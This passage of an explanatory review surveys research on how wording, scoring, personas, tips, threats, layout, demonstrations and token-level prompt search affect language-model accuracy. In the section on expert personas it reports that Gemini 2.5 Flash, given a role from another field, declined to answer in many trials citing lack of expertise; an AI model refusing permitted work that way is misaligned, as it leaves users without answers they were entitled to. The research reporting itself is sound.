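Su and colleagues found similar instability in newer models when they tried 30 different characters as the separator between demonstrations. On MMLU, Gemma 2 9B's score ranged from 30.8% with a question mark to 60.2% with an exclamation mark, and Llama 3.1 70B's ranged from 64.2% to 80.2%. The effect depended heavily on the benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the gap between the best and worst separators was between 1.8 and 10.5 points for the four open models. On a test of everyday knowledge, the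 gap reached 40 points for Llama 3.1 70B, which was larger than for the 8B version.

GPT-4o had the largest spread on MMLU, 45.6 points, but three of the 30 separators account for most of it. It scored 61% with the exclamation mark, 49% with the colon and 33% with the question mark, and between 65% and 79% with the other 27. Su and colleagues used a program to extract the answers from GPT-4o's replies, and had already replaced an earlier version because it extracted answers incorrectly. The low scores could therefore come from the model, the program, or both.

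### How much of it is the scorer?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Ministral 8B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three of the six benchmarks were multiple-choice: ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA, both on school science, and GPQA Diamond. The other three required written answers: NarrativeQA (questions about long stories), MATH (mathematics problems) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). For each benchmark they used 12 templates, which are fixed texts into which each question is inserted. The models always chose the most probable token at each step.

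They then scored the results in two ways. The conventional scorers compared the probabilities of the options on the multiple-choice tests, counted overlapping words on NarrativeQA and extracted the final answer on MATH. SimpleQA had no conventional scorer. The second method used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge each response against the reference answer.

For Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, the conventional scorer gave accuracies from 0.25 to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.28 across the templates. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the judged scores, but 12 scores with that standard deviation can't be more than about 0.025 apart, so this is probably a misprint for 0.017.) The ranking of the four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between the rankings from two templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

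The templates suggest why comparing probabilities worked so badly. One told the model to reply "I have chosen option" and then give its choice, so a compliant reply starts with "I" rather than an option's letter. Others numbered the options from 1 to 4. The forecasts that Guo and colleagues examined failed in the same way, but here the failure is worse with some templates than with others, which makes it look like sensitivity in the model.

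Three further checks support Hua and colleagues. On MATH, where the conventional scorer can recognise equivalent expressions, rankings were as stable without a judge as with one (a correlation of 0.96 for both). On ARC-Challenge, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge gave almost the same results as using Gemini. The judge also reduced the variation for an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, from a standard deviation of 0.141 to 0.018, so the low figures are not simply due to newer models being more robust.

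This casts doubt on the size of the earlier effects, because Sclar and colleagues scored most of their results by comparing probabilities, and Su and colleagues appear to have done the same for the open models. But Hua and colleagues did not vary the separator between demonstrations, so they have not shown that using a judge would remove its effect. Su and colleagues also found a difference inside a model that scoring cannot produce. When Llama 3.1 8B had to look up a word in a list of demonstrations, its attention scores, which estimate how strongly each token influences the answer, were 25% higher for the right entry when the demonstrations were separated by line breaks instead of spaces.

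The objection also has a practical limit. If the shop's software needs the bare label, a wording that makes the model reply in a full sentence breaks the system, even though a judge would mark the reply correct. A judge is the right scorer for measuring what the model knows, but the shop also needs to know how often its software will fail.

### Stable averages, unstable answers

Even with the judge, the results were less stable on harder questions. For the same four open models, the correlation between rankings was 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, 0.74 on OpenbookQA and 0.50 on GPQA. Adding the three commercial models raised the GPQA figure to 0.90. If the commercial models are clearly stronger, every template will place them above the open ones, which raises the correlation without making the order of the open models more reliable.

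For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues also asked three students to mark one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The table gives the share of questions for which the answers were either all correct or all incorrect across the templates.

| Benchmark | Model | Same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 9B | 86% |
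| OpenbookQA | Gemma 2 9B | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma 2 9B | 52% |

Hua and colleagues present these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness. That conclusion is reasonable for ARC-Challenge, but on GPQA the answers to almost half of the questions switched between right and wrong at least once. People marked the answers, so errors by an automatic scorer can't be the cause. On MATH, the demonstrations also changed between templates, so the instability there may not be due to wording alone.

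An average can stay almost still while this happens. If 48% of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond were unstable, that would be about 95 questions. Even if each of them came out right or wrong like the toss of a coin, the standard deviation of the total score would be

$$\frac{\sqrt{95 \times 0.25}}{198} \approx 0.025$$

or 2.5 points. A standard deviation of that size looks reassuring in a table of results, but it is little comfort to someone who asks one of the 95 questions once.

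The 52% comes from a strict measure, which counts a question as unstable if even one of its 12 results differs from the rest. Hua and colleagues also report chance-corrected agreement of 0.67 between the templates on GPQA, which implies that two randomly chosen templates gave different results on at most about one question in six. The sample has only 50 questions, so the 95% interval around 52% runs from roughly 38% to 66%. The figure also covers just one model, with 9 billion weights, on questions that are very hard for it, where near ties are likely.

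### An explanation from inside the model

The instability that remains after careful scoring needs an explanation in the model itself. Liu and Chu propose one based on the Taylor expansion, a standard way to approximate a complicated function near a known point. As a model processes a prompt, it represents the text as a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which each of its layers updates in turn. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states that two prompts with the same meaning produce at some layer, and let $\pi(y \mid h)$ be the probability of the next token $y$. If the two states are close together,

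$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)^{\top} (h_1 - h_0)$$

The gradient $\nabla_h$ measures how quickly the log-probability changes as each number in the state changes. It follows that the difference cannot exceed the size of the gradient multiplied by the distance between the states:

$$|\Delta \log \pi(y \mid h)| \le \|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\| \cdot \|h_1 - h_0\|$$

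If a model brought the states for prompts with the same meaning closer together, the right-hand side would shrink towards zero, and so would the difference in output. Liu and Chu found the opposite in 11 small models from four families. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the states grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient fell too little to offset this, so the limit rose from layer to layer. In most cases, typing errors moved the states furthest apart, followed by changes to spacing or punctuation, and then by replacing words with synonyms.

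They also overwrote the model's hidden state at a chosen layer while it processed one prompt, replacing it with the state from the other prompt. For Qwen1.5 4B on ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer differed between the two prompts by an average of 2.49 without this change, a factor of 12 in probability. Overwriting the state a quarter of the way through the layers reduced the difference to 1.66, halfway to 1.06, and three quarters of the way to 0.73, a factor of about 2. These reductions show that the difference between the states affects the output. The larger effect at later layers is less informative, because fewer layers remain in which the two calculations can diverge again.

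The account explains why prompts with the same meaning can produce different probabilities, but it does not predict which wording will score higher or whether the answer will change. The inequality sets only an upper limit on the difference, so the actual difference may be small even when the limit is high. The approximation is also reliable only when the two states are close, and the main finding is that they move apart. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors and that they examined only the next token, not a whole answer.

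Some of their templates end with "Answer:" and others end right after the options, so a letter's probability may differ between templates partly because the model would put its answer in a different place, even if it would give the same answer. This may also have exaggerated the template's effect in their finding that the template usually explained more of the variation in next-token scores than the question did.

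### Health questions and opinions

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and several medical models on questions from MedMCQA, a medical exam benchmark. It reports that models tended to cope with synonyms and simple paraphrases but often failed when the sentence structure changed or the prompt contained misleading context. Its main example is a 72-year-old smoker with a productive cough and wheezing. With the original prompt, the model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and returned it in the requested JSON format. With different vocabulary, it gave the same diagnosis but used the wrong field names. With a different sentence structure, it diagnosed pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs). This counts as one failure if only the diagnosis is scored, and two if the field names are also checked.

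These are old models, and some of the rewording may have changed the meaning. One of the paper's examples of synonyms replaces "auscultation", listening to the body's internal sounds, with "stethoscope", the instrument used to do it. If such replacements were common, some of the failures would be reasonable responses to a different question.

Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, measured sensitivity without deciding which answers were right. To produce variants, they translated prompts through a series of languages and back into English. They then converted each response into a value $v$, scaled so that its total variance was 1, and divided that variance into three parts:

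$$1 = \underbrace{\text{Var}_I(E[v \mid I])}_{\text{intent}} + \underbrace{E_I[\text{Var}_{p \mid I}(E[v \mid p])]}_{\text{phrasing}} + \underbrace{E[\text{Var}(v \mid p)]}_{\text{remainder}}$$

Here $I$ is what the user wants and $p$ is the prompt that expresses it. A model that responds to meaning should have a large first term, for intent, and a small second term, for phrasing. Across five Llama and Gemma models and five subjects, including health, intent typically explained a larger share of the variance in larger models, but the gains were uneven and often modest. Larger models were also more sensitive to phrasing. Both shares can be larger if the remainder is smaller. Because the method measures consistency, a model that always gave the same wrong medical advice for a given problem could still score well.

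Questions of opinion have no reference answer either, so a test of wording measures how the response changes. Hassid's newsletter *Prompt Engineering 101* (2026) summarises a July 2026 study in which Tapan Parikh of Cornell Tech tested one-word changes on 45 models. Newer models tended to disagree when a user wrote that something "is the better choice, right?", but all 45 agreed more when the last word was "maybe?". Hassid doesn't give the size of these effects. The swap also changes the meaning of the prompt, because "right?" suggests confidence and "maybe?" suggests doubt. It would be reasonable for a model to adjust its tone to a hesitant user, but less reasonable for it to change its view of whether buying a home is better than renting.

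Neutral rewording had less consistent effects in a study of simulated surveys, where a model answers as if it were a particular person. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, replaced the introduction to one question with "Respondents are asked the following question:". With 340 simulated respondents per comparison, the effect had no consistent direction across models. Agreement rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fell for Gemini 3 Flash, but neither change was significant after correction for 87 comparisons. The wording may still have had an effect, since the increase for Claude narrowly missed the usual threshold (0.054 against 0.05). The reported intervals also leave out variation between repeated runs.

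*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that rewording a questionnaire can leave the overall pattern of responses stable but greatly change the results for one model. It compared the official wording of the 62 statements in the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis, with a paraphrased version. Across all models, the average responses to the two versions correlated at 0.92 to 0.94. The study also measured how far each model's position moved when the language of the questionnaire changed. For GPT-3.5, the economic shift was 4.8 points with the official wording but 2.6 with the paraphrase, while the social shift was similar with both (4.2 and 3.8). For some models, the direction of the shift also depended on the wording. A researcher who used only one version could therefore mistake an effect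 of the wording for an effect of the language.

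## Writing a prompt by hand: which common advice survives testing

If a change of wording can help with one question and hurt with the next, a trick that worked on a handful of questions may have worked by luck. Much of the usual advice is also old. *Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) traces most of the advice on classifying text to research on GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were worse at following instructions than newer models and usually received prompts of only a sentence or two.

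The Wharton researchers who compared "please" with "I order you" have since tested three of the best-known tricks. They used GPQA Diamond again and asked each question 25 times with each prompt. For two of the tricks, they added questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question.

### "Think step by step"

Telling a model to write down intermediate results could be expected to help, because the model can use them in the rest of its answer. This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, produced the 2022 record on school mathematics.

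Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, compared "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly, without any explanation or thinking. Among the five models without built-in reasoning, the step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy most for Gemini 2.0 Flash (13.5 points) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (11.7 points). GPT-4o-mini gained 4.4 points, which was not significant. Among the three reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini gained about 3 points each and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3. The prompt also made the reasoning models take 20 to 80% longer to answer, adding about 10 to 20 seconds.

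Even the larger gains overstate how much the instruction to reason helps, because they were measured against a prompt that prohibited reasoning. When Meincke and colleagues gave neither instruction, many of the models wrote out some steps anyway. Part of the 13.5-point gain therefore reflects the harm done by prohibiting reasoning, so adding the instruction to a prompt without that prohibition helps less.

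The instruction also made some models less consistent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 10.1% more of the questions correctly in all 25 trials, but three of the other four models without built-in reasoning did worse on this measure, and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by 17.2 points. Occasional errors on easy questions are enough to cause this. A model that gets a question right 99% of the time has a 78% chance of getting it right 25 times in a row, but at 95% the chance drops to 28%. Its average score can still rise if it does much better on hard questions.

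Step-by-step instructions may not help very small models at all. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) tests models that accept images as well as text on cognitive tasks designed for children. It found that step-by-step instructions lowered the accuracy of models with fewer than 2 billion weights by 23.5 points on vocabulary, 10.1 on understanding sentences and 7.6 on visual puzzles. Fewer of the replies could be scored, so some of the drop may be due to answers in the wrong format.

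Step-by-step prompting can still help a great deal on some tasks. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026), when models reasoned about the effects of policies, accuracy rose from 80.8% with a plain prompt to 95.5% with a step-by-step one. The gain was smaller where the true effect was counter-intuitive. For programming, *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) found that both step-by-step instructions and demonstrations helped GPT-4o little or made it worse. The paper suggests that stronger models have already learned in training what these techniques used to add.

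### Expert personas

Guides from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have suggested giving the model a role, such as "You are a world-class Python developer". The idea is that experts write correct text more often than other people do, so giving the model an expert role should make correct continuations more likely.

*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested eight expert personas and three non-expert ones: a layperson, a young child, and a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese. It ran them on six models, using GPQA Diamond and 300 MMLU-Pro questions on engineering, law and chemistry. On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona significantly improved any model, even when the expert's field matched the question. The only significant gain came from the young-child persona, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 9.8 points (p = 0.005). Across the 66 comparisons (11 personas on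 six models), chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low more than a quarter of the time.

On MMLU-Pro, expert personas brought no significant gain on five of the six models. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which made modest gains with five of the experts, including 8.9 points with the engineer. Some roles made results worse. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was given a role from another field, it declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question, typically citing a lack of relevant expertise. These refusals presumably came from following the role, not from any loss of knowledge.

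Every prompt in this study, including the baseline, came with a system message calling the model "a very intelligent assistant", which could have already provided some of the benefit of a persona. Other studies suggest this did not matter much. Çelebi and Penczynski tested long, detailed prompts with and without a role such as "behavioral economist", and the role alone never had a significant effect on any of four models. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, an expert persona lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 68.6%.

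Personas do change how a response is written. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that detailed expert personas raised scores in five of the eight categories of MT-Bench, including writing and role-play, but lowered accuracy on MMLU in all four subject areas. The MT-Bench judge may reward an expert tone as well as substance. Meincke said in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, that the role shouldn't matter for an established fact but still makes a large difference to the kind of response one gets.

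### Tips and threats

Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, has said that models tend to do better if you threaten them. Others recommend promising them a tip. People take more care when something is at stake, and a model trained on their writing might have learned the same pattern.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, tested eight such additions on five models, using GPQA Diamond and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. The additions included offers of a thousand or a trillion dollars and threats to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy. Five of the 40 comparisons with the baseline were significant on GPQA Diamond, and ten of the 40 were significant on MMLU-Pro. Chance would produce about two in each set, so some of the effects are probably real. But 14 of the 15 came from two models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the clearest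 effects lowered accuracy. One addition was a fake email saying that the model would be shut down if it failed, and the Gemini models sometimes responded to the email instead of answering the question.

The best result was a gain of almost 10 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the engineering questions. The prompt began by calling the model "an expert at academic questions", then told it that it needed money for its mother's cancer treatment, that its predecessor had been killed for careless work, and that it would earn a billion dollars. The same model gained 8.9 points on MMLU-Pro when told it was an engineer, so the expert role may explain the gain, rather than the story about the mother.

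As with politeness, tips and threats had large effects on individual questions that don't show up in the averages. A tip or threat raised the share of right answers to one GPQA question by 36 percentage points and lowered it on another by 28. Meincke and colleagues found no way to predict which questions would benefit, so these effects can't help anyone choose a prompt.

### Layout and long lists of rules

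Many guides recommend headings and bullet points, usually in Markdown, which marks a heading with a hash sign. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested this advice by varying both the format and the number of instructions. Five models each wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules, presented in Markdown, plain text, prose or a table. Five rules stayed the same throughout: a range for the word count, the first word, the closing sentence, the number of paragraphs and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or prohibited particular words. A program checked every rule, and each model had 160 trials at each number of rules. The table below gives the share of essays that followed every rule.

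| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

These figures are consistent with the models following most of the rules. If a model follows each of $N$ rules with probability $r$, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect essay is $r^N$. Sonnet 5's 24% at 40 rules corresponds to an $r$ of about 96.5%, and at that rate only 6% of essays with 80 rules would be perfect. But its 94% at ten rules corresponds to an $r$ of 99.4%, which would have produced 77% perfect essays at 40 rules. Each rule therefore became harder to follow as others were added. Some of this difficulty comes from the task itself, because a short essay has limited room for required words.

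Markdown had no consistent advantage over plain text on any model, and Qwen 35B followed up to 4.8% more of the rules in plain text. Gemini 3.5 Flash's compliance was 18.1 points lower when 40 rules were written as prose than when they were in plain text. Many of the affected replies contained no essay, only what looked like the end of the model's check of the rules. Moving the rules from the system message to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to Sonnet 5.

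Eliav also tested the layout of reference material, using facts about an invented universe. Up to about 64,000 tokens, every model found almost every fact in every layout. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 38% of the questions correctly from plain text and 82 to 87% from the other three layouts. But for Sonnet 5 at 512,000 tokens, plain text was the best of the four. Each figure comes from only 20 questions asked three times, but a gap as large as Haiku's is hard to attribute to chance.

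Instructions about how to format the reply have a better record. In the first Wharton report, such an instruction made GPT-4o answer correctly more consistently. *LEVANTE-bench* tested eight prompts on five small models and, for each task, looked for the prompt with the highest minimum score across the models. On four of the six tasks, this was a prompt that described the task minimally and asked for the answer in JSON.

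### Choosing and ordering demonstrations

Including demonstrations in prompts became standard practice because they improved GPT-3's performance, but researchers soon found that trivial details of the examples could greatly affect results. Lu and colleagues reported in 2021 that reordering the same few demonstrations could reduce a model's accuracy from near the best published result to little better than guessing. An order that worked well on one model often did badly on another.

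In the same year, Zhao and colleagues showed that part of this came from a preference for certain labels. GPT-3 favoured labels that appeared often among the demonstrations, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training text. Their remedy, calibration, measures the preference by replacing the question with something meaningless such as "N/A". If $p_i$ is the probability of label $i$ for the real question and $\bar{p}_i$ its probability for "N/A", the corrected probability is

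$$q_i = \frac{p_i / \bar{p}_i}{\sum_j p_j / \bar{p}_j}$$

Suppose that with the shop's prompt, the model assigns probabilities of 50% to "billing", 40% to "delivery" and 10% to "other" for a message, but 60%, 30% and 10% when the message is replaced with "N/A". After correction, "delivery" leads with 42%, followed by "other" with 32% and "billing" with 26%. Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 points on some tasks without changing the model or the demonstrations. In those cases the model could already tell the messages apart, and the error came from choosing the label with the highest raw probability.

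In 2022, Min and colleagues replaced the labels in the demonstrations with random ones, and accuracy on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell. It seemed that the model could already do the task, and that the demonstrations helped mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format of the answer.

Models now accept prompts long enough to hold hundreds of demonstrations. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, compared four approaches on GPT-4o-mini, using 200 test questions from each of six datasets. Average accuracy was 74.5% with instructions alone and between 76.9% and 77.8% with 100 to 300 fixed demonstrations. A third approach searched a pool of examples for the five most similar to each question and included only those in the prompt. With a pool of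 300, it reached 78.3%, so five similar examples did at least as well as 300 fixed ones, with a much shorter prompt. A simple prompt optimiser, limited to three rounds, scored between 74.0% and 74.3%, no better than the prompt it started from.

Krazius and colleagues found no significant differences, but they tested only the best result on each dataset against the second best. The best led by 2 points on one dataset and by half a point on four, and tied on the sixth. The researchers didn't test larger gaps, such as the one on elementary mathematics, where instructions alone scored 54.5% and retrieved examples 66.0%. Even if the two sets of answers had been unrelated, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.02 or 0.03 for a gap of that size on 200 questions. That p-value isn't corrected for picking the best of nine alternatives, but it suggests that examples can help on some tasks.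 Examples didn't help on BoolQ, where each question comes with a passage that contains the answer.

### Explaining the task

Min and colleagues' result is easiest to understand for tasks a model already knows. Çelebi and Penczynski compared a familiar task with an unfamiliar one, using codebooks that economists had written for human markers. The familiar task was to decide whether a message in a game contained a promise. The unfamiliar task was to judge how many steps ahead a player was thinking about the other players' thinking, based on messages from a voting game and a set of coordination games. They made about 703,000 requests to four models and counted an answer as correct if it matched the label that two people had independently chosen. The table gives GPT 5.4's accuracy in percent.

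| Prompt | Promises | Voting game | Coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line instructions | 73 | 47 | 50 |
| One-line instructions, reasoning on | 83 | 36 | 69 |
| One-line instructions and examples | 90 | 85 | 70 |
| Full codebook | 74 | 81 | 81 |
| Full codebook, reasoning on | 73 | 83 | 81 |
| Full codebook and examples | 88 | 84 | 82 |

Full definitions hardly affected the promise task but raised scores on the other two by more than 30 points. Examples helped on all three when the instructions were short. In the voting game, 13 examples raised accuracy from 47% to 85%, even though the short prompt had already listed the possible labels. The examples seem to have taught the model what the levels meant, so Min and colleagues' finding probably doesn't extend to tasks like this one.

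Reasoning did little to make up for missing information. In the voting game, it lowered accuracy by 11.5 points when the prompt did not explain the levels, perhaps because the model worked out its own definition. With the full codebook, reasoning made no significant difference on any task. More detail could also do harm, since adding the full codebook to the promise task lowered accuracy by almost 10 points when reasoning was on.

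The two smaller models, GPT 5.4-nano and Qwen 3.5 9B, did best in the voting game with full definitions but little or no background. In *DETAIL Matters*, however, Kim (2025) tested GPT-4 and o3-mini on 30 reasoning tasks and found that more specific prompts helped smaller models most. A weak model may benefit from a precise description of the procedure but do worse with pages of theory. *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (2026), a study of software requirements, supports part of this explanation. It found that prompts with long, dense sentences did worse, and it advises against copying exhaustive definitions from technical standards.

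How much detail to include also depends on the category. *Comparing LLM and Fine-Tuned Model Performance on NVDRS Circumstance Extraction* (2026) asked models to find 25 circumstances, such as an argument or a bereavement, in US records of violent deaths. It measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. For the ten circumstances that a simple rule had marked as complicated, detailed prompts scored 0.887 and simple ones 0.792. For the other 15, simple prompts scored slightly higher, at 0.897 against 0.880. Across all 25, detailed prompts would average 0.883 and simple ones 0.855, so detailed prompts were the safer choice when it was unclear which would work better.

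Vague categories are a problem for people too. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the text coding from 14 political science papers with 13 models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers. The models disagreed most about the texts that people also disagreed about. Clarifying an incomplete codebook reduced disagreement among the people and among the more capable models. For the online shop, specifying which category covers a late parcel with a refund request is likely to help more than any role or tip.

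Results may also depend less on wording and layout when the prompt is fuller. Çelebi and Penczynski tried four other layouts of each prompt. With one-line instructions, half of the 12 comparisons for Qwen 3.5 9B showed a significant change, some up and some down, but none did with the full codebook. Paraphrasing the full codebook by translating it into Turkish or German and back changed accuracy by less than a point on every model. Çelebi and Penczynski conclude that much of the brittleness in earlier studies came from incomplete prompts or small models.

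Their test made differences between prompts fairly hard to detect. They kept only messages on which both human markers agreed, which removed many of the borderline cases where a small change in wording is most likely to matter. They also counted a change as significant only at p < 0.001. If two layouts disagreed on a tenth of the 493 voting-game messages, one would have to be almost 5 percentage points more accurate for the difference to count.

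They also suggest paraphrasing a prompt to check it. If the results change, the prompt is probably missing information. That seems reasonable, but a prompt that passes this check can still be incomplete. Paraphrasing the full codebook for promises barely changed accuracy, but adding 21 examples then raised GPT 5.4's score by 14 points.

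## Searching for prompts token by token

People who write prompts by hand try only wordings that make sense to them. A model accepts any string of tokens, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 there are about $3 \times 10^{22}$ strings of five tokens, almost none of them English. Some prompt optimisers search this whole space by treating the prompt as a row of slots and filling each one with whatever token raises the score. The results are often gibberish, but on models from around 2020 they frequently matched or beat ordinary sentences.

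### AutoPrompt

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) searches for prompts for BERT and RoBERTa, two models that fill in a missing word anywhere in a text. To classify a film review with such a model, one can add "this movie was" and a blank after the review, then check whether the model gives a higher probability to "fantastic" or "terrible" in the blank. AutoPrompt replaces "this movie was" with a few trigger tokens, which are the same for every review, and searches for the tokens that make the right label most probable.

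Running the model once for every token in the vocabulary, at every position, would be very slow, so AutoPrompt first estimates which swaps are promising. Let $e_j$ be the embedding of the token now at position $j$, which is the vector the model looks up for it. The loss is $-\log p(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the right label and $x$ the whole prompt, so a lower loss means a more probable right answer. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $e_j$, with its sign reversed so that it points towards a higher probability. If a token $w$ with embedding $e_w$ takes position $j$, the log-probability of the right label changes by approximately

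$$(e_w - e_j)^{\top} g$$

This is the same first-order estimate that Liu and Chu applied to hidden states. Since $e_j^{\top} g$ is the same for every candidate, ranking the vocabulary takes only the products $e_w^{\top} g$:

$$\mathcal{V}_{\text{cand}} = \underset{w \in \mathcal{V}}{\text{top-}k}\ \left[e_w^{\top} g\right]$$

The estimate is accurate only for small changes, but swapping a token replaces its whole vector. AutoPrompt therefore puts each of the $k$ best candidates into the prompt, runs the model on a new batch of examples, and keeps the token that makes the right labels most probable. Shin and colleagues set $k$ between 10 and 100 in most of their searches.

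Suppose the online shop uses this method, and the model gives "billing" a probability of 40% for the message about the kettle. The token at the position in question is "the". To keep the arithmetic short, each embedding has two numbers instead of hundreds, and $g = (0.2, 0.8)$.

| Token | Embedding | $e_w^{\top} g$ | Estimated change in log-probability | Estimated probability | Probability when re-scored |
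|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the (current) | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.20 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| desk | (0.5, 1.0) | 0.90 | +0.70 | 81% | 45% |
| topic | (2.0, 0.2) | 0.56 | +0.36 | 57% | 62% |
| blue | (−1.0, 0.5) | 0.20 | 0 | 40% | not tried |

With $k = 2$, the program re-scores "desk" and "topic". The estimate put "desk" well ahead, but in the real model it raises the probability only to 45%, so the program keeps "topic". A real search combines the results for a whole batch of messages, repeats these steps for many rounds and returns the prompt that did best on the validation set.

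### How large the gains were

On SST-2, where models classify film reviews as positive or negative, RoBERTa scored 91.4% with AutoPrompt's trigger tokens, "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", and 85.2% with the hand-written prompt "this movie was". BERT scored 82.3% with AutoPrompt and 63.2% with the hand-written prompt. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the trigger tokens, because AutoPrompt also selected the words that counted as each label. The hand-written prompt had one word per label, while AutoPrompt could add up the probabilities of several. Going from one word per label to three raised RoBERTa's validation accuracy by about 10 points, more than the 6.2-point gap between its scores with the two prompts.

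This problem does not arise when the model has to complete a fact, such as where someone was born, because the answer is the label. On a test with 41 kinds of fact, BERT got 43.3% right with AutoPrompt's prompts and 31.1% with hand-written ones. The difference varied widely between kinds of fact. For musicians' genres, AutoPrompt's prompt scored 55.4% and the hand-written template "[X] plays [Y] music" scored 0.75%. For capital cities, AutoPrompt's prompt scored 40.2%, well below the 73.9% for the hand-written "[X] is the capital of [Y]".

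Some of the improvement may come from learning which answers are common. Shin and colleagues banned proper nouns and correct answers from the trigger tokens to prevent this, but still found that the prompts often just made the most common label more probable. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues, 2023) reports a version of the same test on 15 models. AutoPrompt beat the hand-written prompts on 12 of them, with an average of 32.6% against 22.0%. But a rule that always gave the most common answer for each kind of fact scored 26.9%. The rule had the advantage of being based on the test answers, but AutoPrompt could have learned much the same thing from its training facts, of which it had up to 1,000 of each kind.

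A prompt quoted in *Unnatural language processing* (2023) raises the same suspicion, because it contains one of the possible answers. When the language model OPT-1.3B had to name the continent [Y] that a place [X] belongs to, "[X] Antarctica = sequelsStationrough [Y]" worked better than "[X] belongs to the continent of [Y]".

### Learning from reward

AutoPrompt needs the task model's gradients. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *RLPrompt*, avoided this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and makes those that earn a high reward more likely. The actions here are choices of token. A small network, the policy, gives every token a probability of coming next in the prompt. The search draws a complete prompt $z$ of $T$ tokens from it, scores the prompt on the task model, and adjusts the policy's weights $\theta$ to maximise the reward $R$:

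$$\max_{\theta}\ R(z), \qquad z \sim \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_{\theta}(z_t \mid z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1})$$

For classification, RLPrompt bases its reward on the gap between the probability of the right label and that of the most probable wrong one. It multiplies the gap by 200 when the answer is right, which makes the gap positive, and by 180 when the answer is wrong, which makes it negative. It then averages the results over the training examples. Earlier attempts at such rewards risked producing a prompt that made one label very probable whatever the input, and the larger multiplier for right answers discourages this.

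Deng and colleagues tested RLPrompt on RoBERTa-large with only 16 training examples per class. Over seven classification tasks, its five-token prompts averaged 75.8%, against 68.6% for short hand-written prompts such as "It was" and 72.2% for demonstrations. AutoPrompt averaged only 56.7%, so its gradient estimates seem to need far more data. On SST-2, RLPrompt scored 92.5%, almost 10 points above "It was" (82.8%) but only 3.5 points above a set of written instructions (89.0%).

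The learned prompts also contained some readable words. Deng and colleagues noticed that words such as "Absolutely" kept appearing in the sentiment prompts, and tried a few of them alone as prompts. "Absolutely" scored 91.7% on SST-2, so this one word provided nearly all of the gain over "It was". It makes sense as a prompt, since "absolutely great" and "absolutely terrible" are common ways to express a strong opinion.

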